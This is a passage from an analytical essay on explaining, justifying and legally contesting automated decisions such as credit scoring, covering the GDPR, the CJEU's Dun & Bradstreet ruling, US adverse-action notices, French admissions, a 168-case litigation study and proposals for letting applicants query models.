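Oh defends approximate explanations as a source of hypotheses, and this defence depends on distinguishing understanding a model from understanding the thing it predicts. If a biologist studying a disease tests each idea on the disease itself, it matters less how closely the explanation matched the model. The defence does not cover our loan applicant if she suspects that her old form counted against her. Her question is about the model, so an explanation that matched it poorly would mislead her.

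### Trust in a system and trust in its user

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. A doctor's trust in a system meets their standard only if she has good grounds for believing the system is reliable, its reliability causes that belief, and the belief leads her to check the system less. A doctor who stops checking because the software is pleasant to use does not meet this standard, even if the system is excellent.

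On this account, explanations do little to justify a doctor's trust in the system. They do not make the system more accurate, and studying an explanation of each output is a form of monitoring. Developers may use explanations to find faults before release, but they still have to test the repaired system to show that it is reliable.

However, Ferrario and Loi think explanations could justify a patient's trust in a doctor who uses AI. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a system that is more accurate, on average, than doctors with her experience. A heat map shows that the pixels most important to the system's output are far from the skin lesion, so she follows her own judgement. If explanations help doctors catch errors in this way, patients have more reason to trust those doctors, because the doctors do not fully trust the system.

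Ferrario and Loi call for experiments to test this. Haag's meta-analysis, which found a small average benefit from explanations, gives it limited support. Ferrario and Loi suggest that explainability can stand in for reliability because there is little data on how well particular doctors perform with AI, but the small benefit makes it a weak substitute. A hospital that wants patients' trust should measure how well its doctors perform with the system.

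### Justifying the model or the decision

The disagreement is partly about what needs justifying. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* ties justification to the use of the model as a whole, for everyone it affects. The opposing view is that a justification must give reasons for the particular decision. Defenders of justifiability use the example of a parole hearing, where it is not enough to show that a psychiatrist is extremely good at predicting who will reoffend. A prisoner who is denied release will want to know how he could still be dangerous, and if the board releases him, the public will want to know how he could no longer be dangerous.

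It makes sense to start with the model because a lender decides thousands of cases by the same method, and any workable method will sometimes be wrong. Some failures also appear only across many cases. For example, the reason in Sam's letter looks acceptable until somebody compares it with how the bank treats white applicants.

But a lender cannot answer every complaint by showing that its model is justified. If our applicant objects that some people with her record repay their loans, the lender can reasonably reply that its method is accurate overall and that it cannot tell in advance who those people are. The same reply fails if she objects that the default belongs to someone else with her name. The model could be just as accurate overall if she were right, so the lender has to check her file.

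Babic and colleagues consider both outcomes and the process behind them. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, finds that this produces a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest first. Even if the final numbers look balanced, the hospital should be open about the change and justify it. They do not think every automated output needs its own justification. Demanding one for each trade by a high-frequency trading system would make little sense, while a patient refused scarce medical care may have a right to one. For decisions between these extremes, they suggest that people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal a court's ruling.

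## Disputes over decisions: legal duties and court records

If our loan applicant thinks the lender was wrong to refuse her, she can complain to the lender and then perhaps to a regulator or a court. European and American law gives her some right to learn how the lender reached its decision, but much less help in showing that the decision was wrong.

### European law

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender, for example, may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the applicant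 consents, but it must then let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase comes from Recital 71, in the regulation's introduction, which guides interpretation but is not legally binding. Lawyers therefore argued for years over whether the right existed, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a dispute about a phone contract.

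The dispute in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was good. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this fell short of the agency's duty under Article 15. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to act because it thought the agency had told her enough, although she had received no further information since the ruling.

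CK went back to court, which appointed an expert. The expert concluded that the agency had to give her at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

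The Austrian court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm does not count as an explanation, because it is not concise or intelligible enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much CK may see. Austria cannot keep a law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

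The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story made up after the decision. The ruling therefore calls for evidence that the output depended on particular data. The explanation should also help CK challenge the decision, but the agency does not have to show that her age or address was a relevant criterion, or that she would have failed to pay.

The agency had to answer, even though the phone company had made the final decision, because of an earlier ruling. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

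Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, so anyone relying on either article should check the current text.

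Tajouri and colleagues observe that neither law explicitly requires a justification. The AI Act comes closest because it mentions accountability, which in legal theory often means showing that a decision meets established standards.

### American credit notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. If it used a scoring system, it must name factors that the system actually scored. Under the official commentary, the lender must disclose the real reason even if the applicant cannot see how that reason relates to creditworthiness, but it need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

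This is a fairly strict duty to explain, but not a duty to justify. In the case where the old application form raised our applicant's score, the lender would have to name the form code and could not cite her income and default instead. The notice rule would not require the lender to justify using the code. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, not from guidance.

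A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that American notices still leave applicants unable to test a decision. If a notice cites a high debt-to-income ratio, the applicant cannot tell from it whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly, whether correcting a disputed debt would change the decision, or how the lender treated similar applicants.

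### Explanation without justification in French admissions

France's university admissions show how an institution can publish a lot about a procedure and still not answer the people it rejects. Until 2018, a national system called APB matched school leavers to courses. Lotteries often decided between equally good candidates for oversubscribed subjects such as law, medicine and psychology, a practice that France's highest administrative court found had no legal basis. APB's replacement, Parcoursup, uses a well-known matching algorithm to combine students' wishes with the universities' selections. Universities set their own selection criteria, which some apply by hand and others with local algorithms.

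Tajouri and colleagues argue that the available explanations answer the wrong question. The education ministry can describe the matching algorithm and cite the law that authorises it. A rejected student with excellent grades usually accepts both, but wants to know why her record was not good enough for this course. She is likely to get a standard reply, because a single department may receive 500 to 1,000 such requests in a short period. About 23,000 students a year formally appeal to the regional education authority.

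At master's level, the explanation given to rejected candidates may itself be false. Tajouri and colleagues cite research by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, who report that the rules forbid selecting candidates by grades, but that one director of a law programme admitted doing so. The official platform then tells rejected candidates that their level was "satisfactory", while those admitted were "excellent". One applicant who wanted to become a notary had a respectable record and had completed internships in the profession. She felt that the university had ignored her internships and her plans, but she could not tell from the word "satisfactory" whether it had.

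Tajouri and colleagues judge the system mostly by whether rejected students accept its reasons. This standard is too demanding, because a course with 100 places and 500 good candidates must reject 400 of them, and some will not accept even a sound justification. A better objection is that the replies leave out the course's selection criteria and how the student compared, so nobody can tell whether the decision was sound.

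### A study of 168 cases

Stewart examined 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions to find what separates successful challenges from failed ones. The cases date from 2012 to 2025, are mostly from the United States, and cover areas such as employment, housing, credit, policing and welfare. Stewart recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained about the system. Full access meant the input data, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. A win meant a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

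| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, challengers with some access won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. The one win without access came in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from its benefits system after a public outcry. All six losses with full access were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

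Detailed explanations seemed to make no difference to whether challengers won. Challengers with access to evidence won about as often whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail, vaguely or not at all. The four who received detailed explanations but no access to evidence all lost.

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not check the COMPAS risk score that a judge had considered in sentencing him, and he lost in the state's supreme court in 2016. By contrast, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law could compare many applicants to iTutorGroup, a tutoring company. The agency found that the company's hiring software was filtering out older people, and the company settled for $365,000.

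Stewart accepts that the pattern does not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never reach a court. Challengers who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims, which removes likely losses from the group with access. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. A company may also settle because it fears what disclosure would reveal.

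The way Stewart collected and classified the cases probably exaggerates the gap further. For regulatory actions, Stewart looked for consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings. Most of these outcomes also meet the study's definition of a win, so those cases were in the sample because the challenger had succeeded. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. A case could therefore be classified as having access because it was well argued. Three of the failures without access involved Uber or Lyft drivers whose claims were subject to arbitration agreements, which would have been an obstacle even with perfect evidence.

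Stewart also classified every case alone. Two weeks later, Stewart reclassified 50 of them and gave the same answer on access for 47 and on outcome for 48. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but not that anyone else would agree. Some of the coding looks wrong. CK's case is listed as a win with full access, although she had spent years trying to get access. Stewart discusses three cases as failures despite access, but the case list records all three as having no access. The number of losses without access is 10 in the main table, 12 in another table and 13 in the case list.

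These errors don't change the overall pattern, since even 13 losses would mean one win in 14. But we cannot tell from the study how much access would improve a typical applicant's chances. Its conclusion is more convincing as a point about proof, because our applicant cannot show that the default on her file belongs to someone else unless she can see the file.

### Errors near the case

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what the applicant's evidence, if she gets any, would have to show before the lender should reverse its decision. They hold the lender to its own standards, as in the definitions from the loan example. A refusal is contestable on the evidence if the true risk for people with her true features is 0.70 or less, and contestable by the outcome if she would have repaid.

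Explanations appear to help when they conflict with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 800 German credit records, kept another 200 for testing, and found a refused applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 marks. According to the counterfactual explanation, the tree would have approved him if he had asked for 38 marks more. It seems absurd that requesting a larger loan should help, and that so small a change should matter. (The tree was a poor one. It was right 68 percent of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 percent of the time.)

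Yet the tree's refusal of this applicant may have been correct, and its approval of the slightly larger request would then have been wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict of this kind guarantees only an error somewhere near the case. In their artificial example, each applicant has one feature, *x*, which equals the true chance of repayment. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. Its model estimates 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

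| *x* (true chance of repayment) | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | approve | refuse |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | approve | approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | approve | approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that someone very similar, at 0.26, would get a loan. If similar people should receive the same decision, the model's mistake is approving the loan at 0.26. The last two rows show a weaker conflict. LIME would correctly report that the model's estimate falls as *x* rises around 0.60, although the estimate should rise. Every decision within 0.1 of the applicant at 0.60 is still right, even though the estimates there are wrong.

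Common sense can also be mistaken. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may have almost identical records, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan agreement. A very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

Freiesleben and colleagues extend their argument to rules about sufficient reasons, such as "anyone with savings larger than the loan should get it". If an anchor shows that the model refuses everyone with a low income and a recent default, the two rules conflict for applicants who fit both, and some of those applicants are getting the wrong decision. The argument is less convincing when the savings rule is correct and our applicant has the savings herself. The refusal is then wrong, but she could have worked this out from the rule and the refusal alone, so the anchor adds nothing to her case.

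### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, incorrect data, and relevant facts that the model left out.

When equally good models disagree about our applicant, which is called predictive multiplicity, some of them must be wrong. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting values, and 70 refuse her while 30 accept her. Either 70 models are wrong, if the evidence supports accepting her, or 30 are, if it supports refusing her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.

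This is a serious criticism of how the lender decides, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal. The 30 percent is the share of models that would have approved her, not the probability that this refusal is wrong. If the evidence supports refusing her, the lender happened to use one of the 70 models that got her case right. This much disagreement seems a good reason for a person to review the file, and perhaps for a policy of favouring the applicant in such cases.

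She has the strongest case if the lender's data is wrong. If the recent default belongs to someone else with her name, the lender can delete it and run the model again. Her score drops from 0.90 to 0.50, and she gets the loan. She has to assume that the model is right about people with her corrected record, but the lender can hardly deny this while using the model to decide applications. Her case also depends on the correction changing the outcome. The stricter model described earlier gives 0.75 to an applicant with a low income and no default, so a lender using that model would have to correct her file but could still refuse her.

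With the third kind of evidence, the applicant accepts that the lender's data and model are correct but adds relevant information they leave out. Perhaps 90 percent of people with her income and credit record default, but a relative will guarantee her whole loan, and the application form had no question about guarantors. If only 10 percent of otherwise similar people with a guarantor default, she should qualify under the lender's own threshold.

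If the lender has no data on such people, however, nobody can calculate the 10 percent, and she has to persuade a member of staff that the guarantee changes the risk enough. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They say the lender should be especially willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or its prediction for her is uncertain.

They support using extra evidence with a proof that a lender with perfect estimates will on average make no more mistakes if it considers more facts. The proof works for a threshold of 0.50, but with our lender's threshold of 0.70, the number of mistakes can rise. Suppose 100 applicants have a default risk of 0.72. The lender refuses them all, which is a mistake for the 28 who would have repaid. A new fact then separates them into 50 with a risk of 0.68 and 50 with a risk of 0.76. The lender accepts the first group, of whom 34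 default, and refuses the second, of whom 12 would have repaid, so it now makes 46 mistakes instead of 28.

The extra fact is still useful, and the principle holds, when each mistake is given the weight that the lender's threshold implies. A threshold of 0.70 makes sense only if the lender considers refusing a good borrower 7/3 times as bad as accepting a bad one. If these mistakes count as 7 and 3 points respectively, the extra fact reduces the total from 196 points to 186.

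Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The regulation gives people a copy of their data and, for many automated decisions, a chance to state their point of view, which covers much of the second and third kinds. A right to know how other models would have decided has weaker support. Freiesleben and colleagues infer it from the right to an explanation and from Recital 71, under which organisations should minimise the risk of errors. CK's case does not establish this right, since the CJEU asked only for the procedure that the agency actually applied.

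### Asking the model more than once

An applicant who gets one counterfactual explanation has to rely on the lender's choice of counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote propose letting her submit several altered applications of her own and see the model's decision on each.

Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he took a personality test, and he brought a discrimination claim. To build his case, he needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. The explanation "You would have been hired if you had a PhD" might have been equally true, but it would have been useless to him. Even if a better result would have got him an interview, he also had to show that his condition explained the result and did not affect his work. He had job reports to support the second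 point, but another candidate with the same test result might not.

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and design their proposal for the first. Explanations that Freiesleben and colleagues find insufficient can still be useful under this lower standard. An error near our applicant's case does not entitle her to the loan, but it may be a good reason for someone to review her file.

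Stewart independently proposes a similar right in more detail. An applicant would have 30 days to ask for access and could submit up to 50 altered applications to the version of the model that decided her case. If a change that ought to be irrelevant turned a refusal into an acceptance, the organisation would have to justify the difference. Ten to fifteen standard tests would cover characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability.

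Fifty queries are enough to change each of 20 features once, but not to test all 190 pairs of those features. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model rejects a woman who is not white. It would still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but would accept her if she were a white man. Tests that change one characteristic at a time would miss this. More queries would help, but they would also make it easier to copy the model or extract private information from it, so both proposals limit the number.

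Applicants may also not know what to ask. The applicant in our example has no reason to suspect the code number on her form, and would probably spend her queries on income, debts and age. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help, since a case worker who had seen ten strange refusals might notice that all ten applicants had used the old form. This would make the scheme considerably more expensive, and they leave open how much cost is reasonable. For simple errors, they recommend the cheaper option of showing applicants their records and asking whether they are correct. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts relative to her income. She might happen to discover the error through a counterfactual, but it would be easier to show her the record.

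Queries also produce reliable evidence only if the lender answers them with the model it uses for real applications. Stewart warns that a company could make its system behave well on standard tests and differently elsewhere, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. The proposed remedy is for regulators to run their own unannounced tests and penalise any company that treats test applications differently from real ones.
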